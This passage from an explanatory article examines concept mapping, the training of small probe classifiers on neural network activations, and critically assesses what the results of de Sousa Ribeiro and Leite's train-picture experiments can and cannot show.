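# Concept mapping in neural networks: where it works and how far its results can be trusted

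## What concept mapping is and what a probe result can show

Concept mapping is a method for interpreting trained neural networks. Researchers feed a network inputs and train small classifiers to predict, from the numbers it computes internally, whether an input has some property that people understand, such as a yellow belly in a photograph of a bird or a long wagon in a drawing of a train. (The method is unrelated to the diagrams of ideas that teachers call concept maps.) *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, by de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite of NOVA University Lisbon, proposed it in 2021 as a way to give understandable reasons for a network's outputs.

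A neural network does arithmetic on its input in layers of simple units. The input is a set of numbers (for a picture, the brightness of every pixel in red, green and blue). Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the output of the last layer mostly agrees with the labels people gave those examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations still vary with the input.

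De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call the trained network under study the main network, and the small classifier that takes its activations as input a mapping network. They drew on neuroscience, where researchers record how groups of neurons respond to a stimulus and work out what the responses encode. Most of the literature calls any small model of this kind a "probe". Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, describes nearly the same set-up with an "object model" and an "observer model", and compares a snapshot of the activations to a brain scan. In all this work, a concept is a property of the input that people have defined and can label, and usually one that the main network does not output. For example, a network that outputs the species of a bird has no output for "yellow belly", but a yellow belly helps to identify some species, so something inside the network may correspond to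 it.

### The procedure

1. Choose a concept and label some inputs for it. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used 800 inputs to train each mapping network, 200 more to choose between versions of it, and 1,000 to test it, with the concept present in about half.
2. Run the labelled inputs through the main network, leaving its weights frozen, and record the activations.
3. Select the activations that the classifier will receive, from one layer or from several. The choice matters a good deal: de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *Concept Probing*, found that a probe's performance depends heavily on where in the network it reads.
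4. Train one small classifier for each concept, with the activations as its input and the concept label as its target.
5. Test the classifier on inputs that played no part in its training.

The same method applies to language models with little change. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) covers concepts such as ambition, democracy and envy. Its labelled data are pairs of sentences built from a common template, where only one sentence in each pair contains the concept.

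In symbols, let x be an input and h the list of activations selected in step 3. The simplest mapping network is a single unit that computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each activation, w·h is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. With two activations h = (2, 0.5), weights w = (1.5, −2) and b = −1, w·h + b = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and p is about 0.73, so the classifier labels the concept as present. Training changes only w and b, to make p high on inputs that have the concept and low on the rest. The classifier divides the space of activations in two with a flat boundary.

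A flat boundary sometimes fails to detect a concept even though the activations encode it. Suppose that one activation is 1 or 0 at random, and that a second activation equals the first when the concept is absent and differs from it when the concept is present. The two activations together fully determine whether the concept is present, yet no flat boundary gets more than three of the four combinations right. A classifier with one hidden layer can get all four. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite therefore allowed a second design, with layers of 10, 5 and 1 units, and argued that linear classifiers are in general not enough for the concepts people care about. But a more flexible probe can learn more of the concept itself instead of reading it from the network. A large enough probe that reads the earliest layer is an ordinary image classifier, which would have learned the concept from the pixels anyway.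 Researchers have not settled whether it is worse to miss a concept the network encodes or to credit the network with one the probe learned, and de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, hedge by running five kinds of probe, two of them linear.

Even a linear mapping network can overfit. In the experiments on train pictures, a mapping network could receive more than 10,000 activations, so a single unit would have over 10,000 weights to fit to 800 examples. With that many weights, it can usually match any labels on the training examples, even random ones, so only its score on new inputs counts as evidence.

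That score needs a baseline too. Allen's main network received chess positions from expert games and predicted which piece the player would move next. A linear probe for "White is ahead in material" reached 77% accuracy on test boards, but White was ahead on 76% of them, so always answering yes would have done almost as well. For "White is in check", true of 4.7% of boards, the probe reached 95%, which always answering no would also reach. Allen recognized this problem and also reported the F1 score, which combines the share of the probe's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it catches. The F1 score was only 0.09 for check but 0.86 for material, and Allen concluded that even a linear model predicts material advantage with high accuracy. That seems too generous, because always answering yes also gives an F1 of 0.86. The larger probes reached 81% accuracy, a modest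 gain over always answering yes. Balanced test sets avoid most of this problem. When half of 1,000 test inputs have the concept, guessing will nearly always score between 47% and 53%, so a score well above that range is unlikely to be luck.

### From decodable to used

If a mapping network for "yellow belly" scores 95% on new, balanced photographs, the concept is decodable, meaning that a classifier of that size can predict it well above chance from the same main-network activations. The score does not establish either of two stronger claims that people usually want to make: that the main network learned the concept, meaning that training made it decodable, or that the main network uses the concept, meaning that its output depends on it.

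It is rather easy to decode a concept from a network's activations. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues treat higher accuracy as a sign that the activations carry more information about the concept, which is reasonable when comparing layers. But the activations are a fixed function of the input, so they cannot contain information about the concept that the input lacked. In the notation of information theory, I(c; h) ≤ I(c; x), where c is the concept, h is the activations, x is the input, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If a person can see the yellow belly in the photograph, the information was in the pixels before the main network processed them. The layers can put that information into a form that a small classifier can pick up.

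How much the layers need to rearrange the information varies with the material. In the same study, the three researchers trained a linear model to predict concepts directly from the images, without the main network. It scored 0.84 on concepts in traffic signs, such as whether a sign is blue, but only 0.52 on concepts in the train pictures, barely better than guessing. A linear probe with 85% accuracy would therefore be unimpressive on the traffic signs, but on the train pictures it would mean that the layers had rearranged the information substantially.

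A network's layers may rearrange their input in a way that makes a concept easier to read without having learned to do so. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) adopts the common rule that if a linear probe separates examples of a concept from unrelated examples, this is evidence that the model has learned the concept. This evidence is limited, because layers with random weights also rearrange their input and may make some concepts easier to read by chance. To attribute the result to training, researchers have to fit the same kind of probe to an untrained copy of the network and find that it does clearly worse. A related check uses a control task with arbitrary labels, where any success comes from the probe alone. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), for instance, trains a control probe alongside the real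 one at each checkpoint and uses the difference between the two.

Whether the network uses the concept is another separate question, as a very small network can show. Its input is two independent bits, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two hidden units copy them, so h1 = x1 and h2 = x2. The network's task is to output the first bit, which it does by giving h1 a weight of 1 and h2 a weight of 0. A probe trained for the concept "the second bit is 1", with w = (0, 10) and b = −5, gives the following results.

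| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Probe's estimate that x2 = 1 | Output | Output after flipping h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.993 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 1 | 1 |

The probe is right every time, and flipping h2 never changes the output. The second bit is perfectly decodable and entirely unused.

The example also shows that a network can encode a concept without having learned it. Suppose that h2 happened to copy x2 because of its initial weights, and that its outgoing weight was 0 throughout training. Training changes a unit's incoming weights in proportion to their effect on the output error. Since h2 has no effect on the output, its incoming weights never change, and the concept is as decodable before training as after it.

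This example depends on the two bits being independent. Suppose that x2 always equals x1 in the data. A probe for the second bit could then use h1 alone and still be right every time, and flipping h1 would change the output. A researcher might well conclude that the network uses the second bit, when it actually computes its output from the first. Real concepts are often correlated in this way. For example, long trains have more wheels, and birds with yellow bellies often have yellow breasts.

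Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) warn in their survey of the field, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, that because researchers train the probe separately from the main network, it may detect a mere correlation between activations and concept. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, distinguish association from causation using two questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. "What if I see?" concerns association, and observation is enough to answer it, while "What if I do?" concerns the effect of a change and requires knowledge of causes. A probe's accuracy is evidence of association. To find out whether the network uses the concept, researchers have to change the activations and record what happens to the output. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2025) start from this kind of hypothetical scenario in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural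 Network*.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, who invented the method, acknowledged this limit from the beginning. Their mapping networks feed an ontology, a formal list of concepts with logical rules that relate them. If the readouts are "long train" and "freight train", and the rules classify every long freight train as type B, then the readouts and rules together justify the main network's output "type B". De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call such justifications plausible accounts of how the network might have reached its result, and compare them to the reasons people find for a choice after making it. A justification of this kind can be logically valid even if the main network reached its output in a different way.

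### What makes a main network poor

Whether concept mapping works on a network that performs badly depends on why it performs badly. An untrained network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input, sometimes in an informative way, so a probe may succeed on it. If training stops early, the weights are only partly adjusted to the task. Researchers study this stage through checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, and can check whether a concept becomes decodable before or after the output becomes accurate. A network with too little capacity has too few units or layers to compute what the task requires, so it performs badly even after training finishes, and more training would not help.

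Mapping networks could also help diagnose why a generally accurate network got a particular image wrong. If the bird's belly is plainly yellow but the probe's output is "absent", the fault may lie in the layers up to that point. If the probe's output is correct but the species is wrong, the fault may lie in the later layers. However, a mapping network that errs on 5% of inputs is poorly suited to diagnosing a main network that errs on 1%, because many of the faults it indicates will be false alarms.

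A network can also be poor despite excellent accuracy. If nearly every ship in a collection of photographs floats on open water, a network can classify ships by the water and score very well, even on test photographs if they come from the same collection. It will fail on a ship in dry dock, but nobody could detect this defect from the accuracy figure. A probe for "hull" might even succeed on such a network, since hulls and water appear together in the data.

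A low accuracy does not necessarily mean that a network is poor. The main networks in *On the Performance of Concept Probing* include one that classifies 54.65% of photographs of places correctly and one that classifies 59.60% of photographs of clothes correctly, compared with 84.2% for the network for everyday objects. The places fall into 365 categories, so blind guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time. The clothes fall into only 12, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The clothes collection is also known to contain wrong labels, so some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. Allen's chess network matched the expert's choice of piece on 37% of test boards and 40% of the boards it was trained on. The gap is so small that memorising the training boards was not its problem. Three layers of 128 units may have been too few, or the position alone may not determine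 which piece an expert will move, in which case no network would get close to 100%.

### Related methods, and who supplies the concept

Several other methods connect activations to concepts, but they differ from concept mapping in what they train and when. A concept activation vector comes from a linear classifier much like the formula above. It is the direction at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary, and researchers take it to point towards "more of the concept". They can then nudge the activations along that direction and measure how the probability of a class changes, which goes some way towards testing whether the network uses the concept, a step that plain probing lacks. Mapping networks can be nonlinear and combine several layers, and their outputs feed into logical rules. In a concept bottleneck model, designers build the concepts in from the start. One layer has a unit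 for each concept, training uses both concept and task labels, and the rest of the network computes its output from that layer. The concepts therefore feed into the output by design, but one must build or retrain the network. Sparse autoencoders do not need concept labels. Researchers train an additional network to reconstruct the activations from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time, then name each feature by inspecting the inputs that activate it. Concept mapping requires researchers to name the concepts first, and somebody must annotate a dataset, as *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) notes of supervised methods generally. It also cannot reveal unexpected concepts, since probing, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), can identify only concepts that researchers were already looking for and had defined precisely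 enough to label.

In all of these methods, a person supplies the word. Concept mapping defines "yellow belly" by a list of photographs with the label and a list without it, and the classifier has no other information about what the word means. Philosophers distinguish a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes what follows from it. For example, a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, applies this distinction to claims that a network trained to recognise hangars has learned the concept "airplane". The researchers have found a part of the network that responds to certain regions of certain pictures. People see airplanes in those regions, but the regions also contain shiny tubes with horizontal bars, and the examples alone can't show which description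 fits what the network represents. Räz connects this to W. V. Quine's argument about the indeterminacy of reference. Quine argued that the observable occasions on which a speaker uses a word can fit more than one account of what the word refers to.

The label a neuron receives can depend on the images used to label it. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports an experiment with network dissection, a method that labels single neurons by comparing the image regions that excite them with regions that people have marked and named. The researchers labelled the same neurons in the same network twice, using two different collections of marked images. Of 123 strongly activated neurons, 69 received labels for very different concepts, and only 7 of those 69 responded strongly to both concepts. A good score does not remove the problem, although *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen,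 Eggen and Strümke, 2025) says it is widely assumed that an accurate probe yields a vector that faithfully represents its concept.

The choice of name is still not arbitrary, because rival descriptions that agree on the labelled examples can differ on others. Räz suggests using artificial datasets and combining methods as a partial remedy. For example, one can show the main network a steel pipe to find out whether a probe for "airplane" responds to airplanes or to shiny tubes.

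## Reading concepts from accurate classifiers of train pictures

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite first tested concept mapping on artificial pictures of trains, drawn by a program that also records what each picture contains. *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite, 2020) describes the collection of 500,000 pictures, each 152 by 152 pixels. Each picture shows a locomotive with one to four wagons, in thin lines over a random piece of a photograph. The trains imitate drawings that J. Larson and Ryszard Michalski used in 1977 for research on learning rules from examples.

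The program varies most features of a train at random, including wheel size, the gaps between wagons, the shapes of walls and roofs, and the tilt of the whole train, which can reach 30 degrees either way. It also thickens some of the walls and leaves out up to 10% of a train's pixels. A wagon can be empty or hold up to three geometric figures, such as circles, hexagons or diamonds. A short wagon is 24 pixels long and a long one 34, so a classifier for "has a long wagon" has to detect a ten-pixel difference in a tilted, incomplete drawing on a busy background. This helps explain why a linear model barely beat guessing on the raw pictures.

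### The rules and the three networks

The ontology starts from single wagons. A wagon with at least one circle inside is a passenger car, and a wagon that holds other figures but no circle is a freight wagon. A reinforced car has two walls on each side. From these parts the rules define three types of train:

- Type A is a war train, which has a reinforced car and a passenger car, or an empty train, whose wagons are all empty.
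- Type B is a passenger train, which has a long passenger car or at least two passenger cars of any length, or a long freight train. A freight train has at least two freight wagons, and a long train has at least two long wagons or at least three wagons of any length.
- Type C is a rural train, which has an empty wagon, a loaded wagon and no long wagons, or a mixed train, which has at least one freight wagon, one passenger car and one empty wagon.

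A train with three short wagons that hold a circle, a hexagon and a diamond is type B because it is both a freight train and a long train. It counts as a freight train because it has two freight wagons, and as a long train because it has three wagons. The types can overlap. For example, a train with two passenger cars, one of them reinforced, is both type A and type B.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained three main networks, each a yes-or-no classifier for one type. The networks differ in design, but all begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in the picture, and end with dense layers, in which every unit receives all the activations of the previous layer. Each network trained on 25,000 pictures, half of them of its type, and reached about 99% accuracy on 10,000 test pictures. Its only training labels were for the type, with none for freight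 wagons, circles or any other concept in the rules.

### When a concept is relevant

The hypothesis was that a mapping network can read a concept from a main network if the concept is relevant to the main network's task. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite defined relevance through the ontology, before looking at any activations. Let T be the general rules, x a train, and A a set of facts about it. A concept C1 is relevant to a concept C2 if there is some set of facts A for which three conditions hold:

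1. T and A together do not imply C2(x).
2. T, A and C1(x) together do imply C2(x).
3. T, A and C1(x) do not contradict one another.

This means that, in at least one situation, learning that the train falls under C1 lets us conclude that it falls under C2. "Freight train" is relevant to "type B" in this way. If we know only that x is a long train, the rules do not yet make it type B, since many long trains carry no freight. Adding that x is a freight train makes it a long freight train, and so type B, without contradiction. The third condition is needed because a contradiction implies everything in classical logic. Without it, any concept would pass if A included the statement that x does not fall under that concept.

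A concept is relevant to a main network if it is relevant to what the network's output represents. This definition depends only on the ontology's rules, so it does not guarantee that a particular network uses the concept. The network might reach 99% accuracy in a way that the ontology does not describe.

### Eleven concepts in three networks

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried to read 11 concepts from each of the three main networks. They trained each mapping network on 800 pictures and averaged the results over 20 repetitions with different balanced samples. The inputs were the activations entering and leaving the dense layers.

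The relevant concepts generally gave the highest accuracies and the irrelevant ones the lowest. Probes read "has a reinforced car" most accurately from network A, where it helps to define a war train, and "rural train" most accurately from network C. The comparison across networks is the most persuasive part of the experiment because the concept, the kind of picture and the probe designs stay the same. If the probes learned the concepts entirely by themselves, their accuracies should be similar across the three main networks. The main networks also differ in design, so the control isn't perfect, but those differences would not obviously favour exactly the concepts that each task needs.

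One of three exceptions to the pattern is "has a long wagon", which is relevant to type B but which mapping networks read from network B less well than the other relevant concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite explain that the concept is redundant, because once we know whether a train is a long train and whether it is a passenger train, knowing whether it has a long wagon doesn't help us decide whether it is type B. This is plausible, but "has a freight wagon" is also redundant once we know whether the train is a freight train, and a mapping network read that concept from network B with 96.8% accuracy. Redundancy may therefore allow a network to drop a concept without forcing it to, and we cannot predict from the rules alone whether it will.

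"Long train" is irrelevant to type C by the formal definition, but it could be decoded from network C. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to a bias in the data, since most type C trains are long. Part of that bias follows from the rules. A mixed train needs a freight wagon, a passenger car and an empty wagon, and no wagon can be two of these at once, so every mixed train in the pictures has at least three wagons and counts as long. The score is consistent with network C encoding length because it helps to recognise mixed trains, but also with the network encoding something correlated with length, such as the number of wagons.

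The remaining exception is "has an open-roof car", which no mapping network could extract from any of the three main networks. This fits the hypothesis, since none of the rules for the three train types mentions roofs, and it shows that these probes do not extract every concept. But a missing roof is a small detail in a noisy drawing, so the concept may just be hard to see. The study cannot separate the two explanations because none of its main networks needed roofs. A further experiment could train a fourth main network on a train type that depends on open roofs and test whether the concept can be decoded from it.

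For the later tests, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite kept the four relevant concepts with the highest accuracy in each main network, giving 12 combinations of network and concept. With all the dense-layer activations as input, accuracy for these combinations ranged from 93.7% to 99.5%. The later results therefore come from the method's best cases.

These accuracies may be high because relevant concepts correlate with the main network's output. Every war train, for example, is type A. If one in ten of the pictures without a war train showed some other type A train, a mapping network that read only a perfectly accurate "type A" output would score 95% on war trains. The 99.5% accuracy for reinforced cars is harder to explain this way, because a train with reinforced freight wagons and no passenger car is not type A, so the output alone would mislead the mapping network.

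### The comparison with raw pictures

A mapping network is useful in practice only if it takes fewer resources than training an ordinary image classifier for the same concept. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite therefore trained convolutional networks on the raw pictures, with the same concept labels, and compared the two approaches using different amounts of training data, up to about 1,000 examples. They gave the convolutional networks a fair chance in one respect, by using a validation set to choose the best of 22 designs, each similar to a main network or simpler. They tried only two designs for the mapping networks.

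The mapping networks were usually more accurate, and their lead was largest when there were few examples. They were also much smaller. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite take this to suggest that the activations are in a sense closer to human concepts than the pixels are, provided the concepts matter for the main network's task.

That conclusion holds for small numbers of labels. The layers of a main network had already put the pictures into a form from which 1,000 labels or fewer were enough, while a new convolutional network had to learn from the same few labels both how to find a train and what makes it a freight train. But the mapping network also drew on the 25,000 pictures with type labels used to train the main network, which the convolutional network never received. Since the types are made up of these same concepts, a convolutional network with 25,000 concept labels might well have caught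 up. The comparison concerns how much new labelling and training a classifier needs, and using the activations takes less partly because the main network has already been trained.

The raw-picture baseline also doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from training, because de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did not run the mapping networks on untrained copies of the main networks. Their evidence that training matters comes from the differences between relevant and irrelevant concepts. The baseline doesn't add to that evidence because it covers only relevant concepts. Neither result is evidence about whether a main network uses a concept.

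### What the labels cost

Nobody had to label the train pictures by hand. The program that drew them recorded some of the labels, and a reasoner derived the rest from the ontology, giving each picture 39 yes-or-no attributes. Photographs usually need a person to label them, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that a dataset for a single concept may take substantial human effort. The train experiment's design requires 1,000 labelled pictures to train and select each mapping network, plus 1,000 for testing.

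De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues later measured how far this number can fall, using the same 11 train concepts and five collections of photographs. Accuracy on relevant concepts levelled off at around 200 training examples. With 250, the probes averaged 97.3% of their highest accuracy with any amount of data, so a probe that peaks at 96% would score about 93%. Probes for irrelevant concepts needed more examples and were still significantly less accurate.

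For the trains and the traffic signs, the researchers trained probes on pictures from the main network's training set and found no significant loss of accuracy, even when they used no other pictures. A team that wants to examine its own network may therefore need new labels but no new pictures.

The probes can also be trained with some wrong labels. When the researchers randomly reversed 20% of the training labels, accuracy fell by 9.3% in relative terms, and the damage grew much faster beyond 30%. Human mistakes did more harm. In the collection of bird photographs, 18.2% of the labels for the chosen attributes were wrong, and training on them lowered accuracy by 13.1%, although there were fewer wrong labels than in the 20% test. Nearly all of these errors marked an absent attribute as present. Random errors partly cancel out, but errors in one direction train the probe to predict "present"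 too often. The researchers had to relabel part of the bird collection before they could use it, and such work makes the method laborious.

Existing class labels can sometimes be used to label concepts. An international convention fixes the shape, colours and symbol of each traffic sign, so a picture labelled as a stop sign can also be labelled as showing an octagon with a red background. This saves a great deal of work, but where the class determines the concept, a probe can score well by recognising the class instead.

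Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of concept labels needed. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) assumes that only a small part of the main network's training data has concept labels. It trains on the activations for the labelled and unlabelled examples together and chooses the best layer separately for each concept. *Justifying the Output of Neural Networks by Guiding the Training with Ontologies* (2025), Patronilo's master's dissertation at NOVA, calls the labels that concept mapping requires a "significant work overhead" and trains a new network without any. One part of the network identifies concepts in the raw data, and another solves the task from those concepts. An ontology turns the concepts into justifications, which Patronilo compares with those from concept mapping.

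This removes the labelling work but explains a different network, so someone who wants to understand a main network already in service learns about its replacement instead. Also, if the training relies on type labels and the rule that every rural or mixed train is type C, the two concepts could swap names and every predicted type would still be correct. Other rules may distinguish them, but where the rules treat two concepts alike, only labelled examples can show which is which.

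### Finding the activations that matter

To find a small set of activations that works as well as the full 10,000 or more, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite designed a search procedure called Input Reduce. It goes through the main network from the output back towards the input:

1. Begin with an empty "best set" and the layer nearest the output.
2. Form a candidate set from the best set and all the units of the current layer.
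3. Train a mapping network on the candidate set and measure its accuracy on the validation pictures.
4. If the accuracy is higher than any so far, or equal with fewer activations, save the candidate set as the new best set.
5. Rank the activations in the candidate set by importance, remove the least important 20%, and return to step 3. After a fixed number of rounds without improvement (eight in this experiment), stop working on this layer.
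6. Move one layer back and return to step 2. End the search when a whole layer brings no improvement, or when there are no layers left.

They ranked the inputs by disturbing one at a time and measuring how much worse the mapping network did. The table gives the test results for the 12 combinations. The starting number of activations was 10,480 for network A, 10,464 for B and 10,608 for C.

| Main network | Concept | Accuracy with all dense-part activations | Accuracy after Input Reduce | Activations kept |
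|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has a freight wagon | 0.937 | 0.926 | 453 |
| A | War train | 0.972 | 0.993 | 4 |
| A | Empty train | 0.994 | 0.994 | 2 |
| A | Has a reinforced car | 0.995 | 0.993 | 4 |
| B | Has a freight wagon | 0.968 | 0.963 | 2,374 |
| B | Passenger train | 0.949 | 0.943 | 1,107 |
| B | Long train | 0.967 | 0.970 | 534 |
| B | Freight train | 0.952 | 0.949 | 1,247 |
| C | Has a freight wagon | 0.946 | 0.950 | 519 |
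| C | Rural train | 0.982 | 0.992 | 7 |
| C | Mixed train | 0.948 | 0.975 | 14 |
| C | Has a long wagon | 0.981 | 0.981 | 12 |

On average the procedure kept 5% of the activations, and accuracy hardly changed. For war trains it cut the input from 10,480 activations to 4 while accuracy rose from 0.972 to 0.993. Removing inputs can raise accuracy because the mapping network can fit coincidental patterns in the training pictures, and each useless input adds more of them.

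The average hides a large gap between two groups of concepts. Six concepts needed 14 activations or fewer, and the other six, including all four in network B, needed between 453 and 2,374. The search removes a fifth of the candidates at a time and keeps the best set it finds, so a smaller set may exist. The discarded activations may also carry the concept, because if 50 units carry the same information, the search can keep any 4 of them. The counts therefore don't establish that network A has only a few "war train units" or that network B spreads its concepts over hundreds. A few activations are still enough to read "war train", which makes the simplest form of overfitting much less of a concern, since a mapping network with four inputs has little room to memorise 800 labels.

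Later work gives Input Reduce some further support. In the study of probe data, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compared mapping networks that used Input Reduce with four other kinds of probe. When they had the most training data, the mapping networks were significantly more accurate on seven of the eight main networks. They had an advantage, though, because they could combine units from several layers while every other probe read one layer at a time. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues have since proposed a method for choosing the layer automatically, which would also help the simpler probes.

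### Covering parts of the picture

A high score could still come from a coincidence in the pictures. To check whether the mapping networks respond to the relevant parts of a picture, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite slid a grey square across each picture, ran every covered version through the main network, and recorded how the mapping network's output changed with the square's position. In one example, the mapping network for "freight train" changed its output only when the square covered one of the train's two freight wagons. In another, a train had two long wagons, and the output for "has a long wagon" dropped only when the square partly covered both, as it should, since one long wagon is enough to satisfy the concept.

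They made 1,200 such maps, from 12 mapping networks and 100 pictures, and inspected them by eye. They report that in 94% of the images they could precisely understand the map in light of the concept. They call this strong evidence that the mapping networks locate their concepts correctly.

The examples are convincing, but the 94% is hard to interpret. The people who judged the maps had built the method and knew which concept each map was supposed to show, and they did not report how many maps would have seemed understandable under a wrong label. Maps for "freight train" and "long train" may look much alike, because covering a wagon affects both. The grey square also hides the wagon along with its contents, so it can show that a mapping network depends on that part of the picture, but not whether the circle or the shape of the wall matters. A stricter test would ask judges to name the concept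 from an unlabelled map, or would use the picture generator to swap a circle for a hexagon and change nothing else.

### Justifications for the output

The mapping networks supply their readouts to the ontology as facts. A reasoning program then searches for justifications, which are sets of facts and rules that prove the main network's output but would not prove it if any fact or rule were removed. One picture can have several justifications.

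De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested this on 1,000 pictures for each main network, all showing the type of train that the network recognises. They counted a justification as correct if it used only readouts that were true of the picture.

| Main network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
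| C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues sum this up as 90% correct in *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, the slides for a later talk. They then discuss cases without an ontology, where they derive the rules from the readouts. A wrong readout spoils a justification only if the proof uses it, which is why network B could do best here even though its mapping networks were on average the least accurate of the three.

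The percentages measure something narrower than the word "justification" suggests. The ontology that produces the justifications was also used to assign the types, so if the readouts are true and the picture shows a type B train, a proof of "type B" will exist as long as the chosen concepts are sufficient for one. Convolutional classifiers trained on the raw pictures, with no connection to the main network, would have produced equally good justifications if they had been equally accurate. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite therefore caution that the justifications are "not necessarily a representation of how neural networks really reach their outputs". In later work they edited the activations of the train networks to see how the outputs responded, which tests more directly what the networks use.

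### Only accurate networks

All three main networks were right about 99% of the time, so the experiment cannot show how concept mapping behaves on an inaccurate network. The test of the justifications was even easier, because it used only pictures for which "yes" was the right answer. If network B mistook a rural train for type B and every readout was correct, "type B" could not be derived from the readouts using the rules, so the method would find no justification.

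A missing justification could therefore serve as a warning that the output is wrong, but false alarms would again be a problem. Network B makes mistakes about 1% of the time, while 3.0% of the type B pictures had no justification. A smaller share of the warnings could be false for a main network that is wrong on a third of its inputs, if the mapping networks stayed as accurate, but the study did not test whether they would.

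The nearest evidence comes from de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' study of probe data, which varied the size of the main networks. For the train pictures, they froze the convolutional layers and retrained larger and smaller versions of the dense layers. Shrinking the networks lowered the probes' average accuracy by 3.9%, perhaps because smaller layers have to compress what they encode. The accuracy of mapping networks hardly fell, probably because they can pick units from several layers, including the frozen convolutional ones. But to isolate the effect of size, the researchers kept only main networks whose accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. This excluded networks too small to do the task well, which would have been the informative ones here. The probes became less accurate while the main networks' accuracy barely changed, so how easily a probe can read a network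 depends at least partly on something other than how well the network performs.

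## Telling apart networks that solve the same task differently

In the train experiment, every justification came from rules that people had written in advance. Two main networks that recognise type B equally well by different means would therefore get the same justifications if their readouts were equally accurate. In *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) kept the train pictures and the mapping networks, but instead of using the ontology's rules, they used a program to find rules that connect each main network's outputs with the readouts from its activations. If two networks solve a task differently, the rules found for them may differ too.

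### Learning the rules from the readouts

Fulde (2023), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, a student's review with the same title as the study, describes the procedure:

1. Train a mapping network, here always a single unit, for each concept on 800 labelled pictures.
2. Drop every concept whose mapping network is less than 90% accurate.
3. Run 3,000 pictures through the main network. For each picture, record the main network's output and the readouts of the remaining mapping networks.
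4. Sort the pictures into positive and negative examples by the main network's output, whether or not that output is correct.
5. Search for a short rule that, given only the readouts, says "yes" to the positive examples and "no" to the negative ones.
6. Test the rule on 1,000 other pictures.

In symbols, let K be the collected readouts and C the concept that the main network outputs. The search looks for a rule H such that

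K ∪ H ⊨ C(p) for every positive example p, and K ∪ H ⊭ C(q) for every negative example q,

where ⊨ means "logically implies". Since some readouts are wrong, there may be no short rule that meets both conditions for all 3,000 pictures. Programs of this kind then return approximations together with measures of their accuracy, according to *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), which uses such a search to label single neurons.

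Because of step 4, the rules describe how the main network classifies the trains, not the trains' true types. If a main network wrongly classified every train with a hexagon as type B, those trains would become positive examples, and the search could find the rule "type B = has a hexagon", as long as somebody had supplied that concept.

Ferreira and colleagues started with the same 11 concepts as in the earlier study and repeated the whole process 20 times. The most frequent rule for network B was:

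type B = (freight train and long train) or (passenger train and not empty train)

The ontology defines type B as a passenger train or a long freight train, so the search recovered the definition with one addition, "and not empty train". When the readouts are correct, this addition changes nothing, because a passenger train has at least one wagon with a circle in it. It matters only when a mapping network's output is wrong, for instance when the readouts for one picture include both "passenger train" and "empty train". The addition may therefore compensate for errors in the mapping networks rather than describe anything in network B. For networks A and C, the most frequent rules matched the ontology exactly. On average, each rule used only 3 of the 11 concepts.

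### Two measures of fidelity

Ferreira and colleagues scored the rules in two ways. Fidelity to the main network is the share of test pictures on which the rule, applied to the readouts, gives the same answer as the main network. Fidelity to the dataset is the share on which the rule, applied to the true concept labels, gives the true type. This second score measures whether the rule is right about trains and does not involve the main network.

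Suppose that network A correctly classifies a picture of a war train as type A, but the mapping network for "war train" fails to detect the concept. The rule "war train or empty train" then gives "not type A" when applied to the readouts and "type A" when applied to the true labels. The picture therefore counts against the rule's fidelity to the network but not against its fidelity to the dataset.

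Leite and colleagues also tried a set of concepts that described only whole trains, one that described only wagons, and one from which they deliberately left out concepts that the types require. The table gives their reported averages in per cent, with fidelity to the network before the slash and fidelity to the dataset after it.

| Concepts supplied | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
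| The original 11 | 99.7 / 99.9 | 98.7 / 99.8 | 99.3 / 99.5 |
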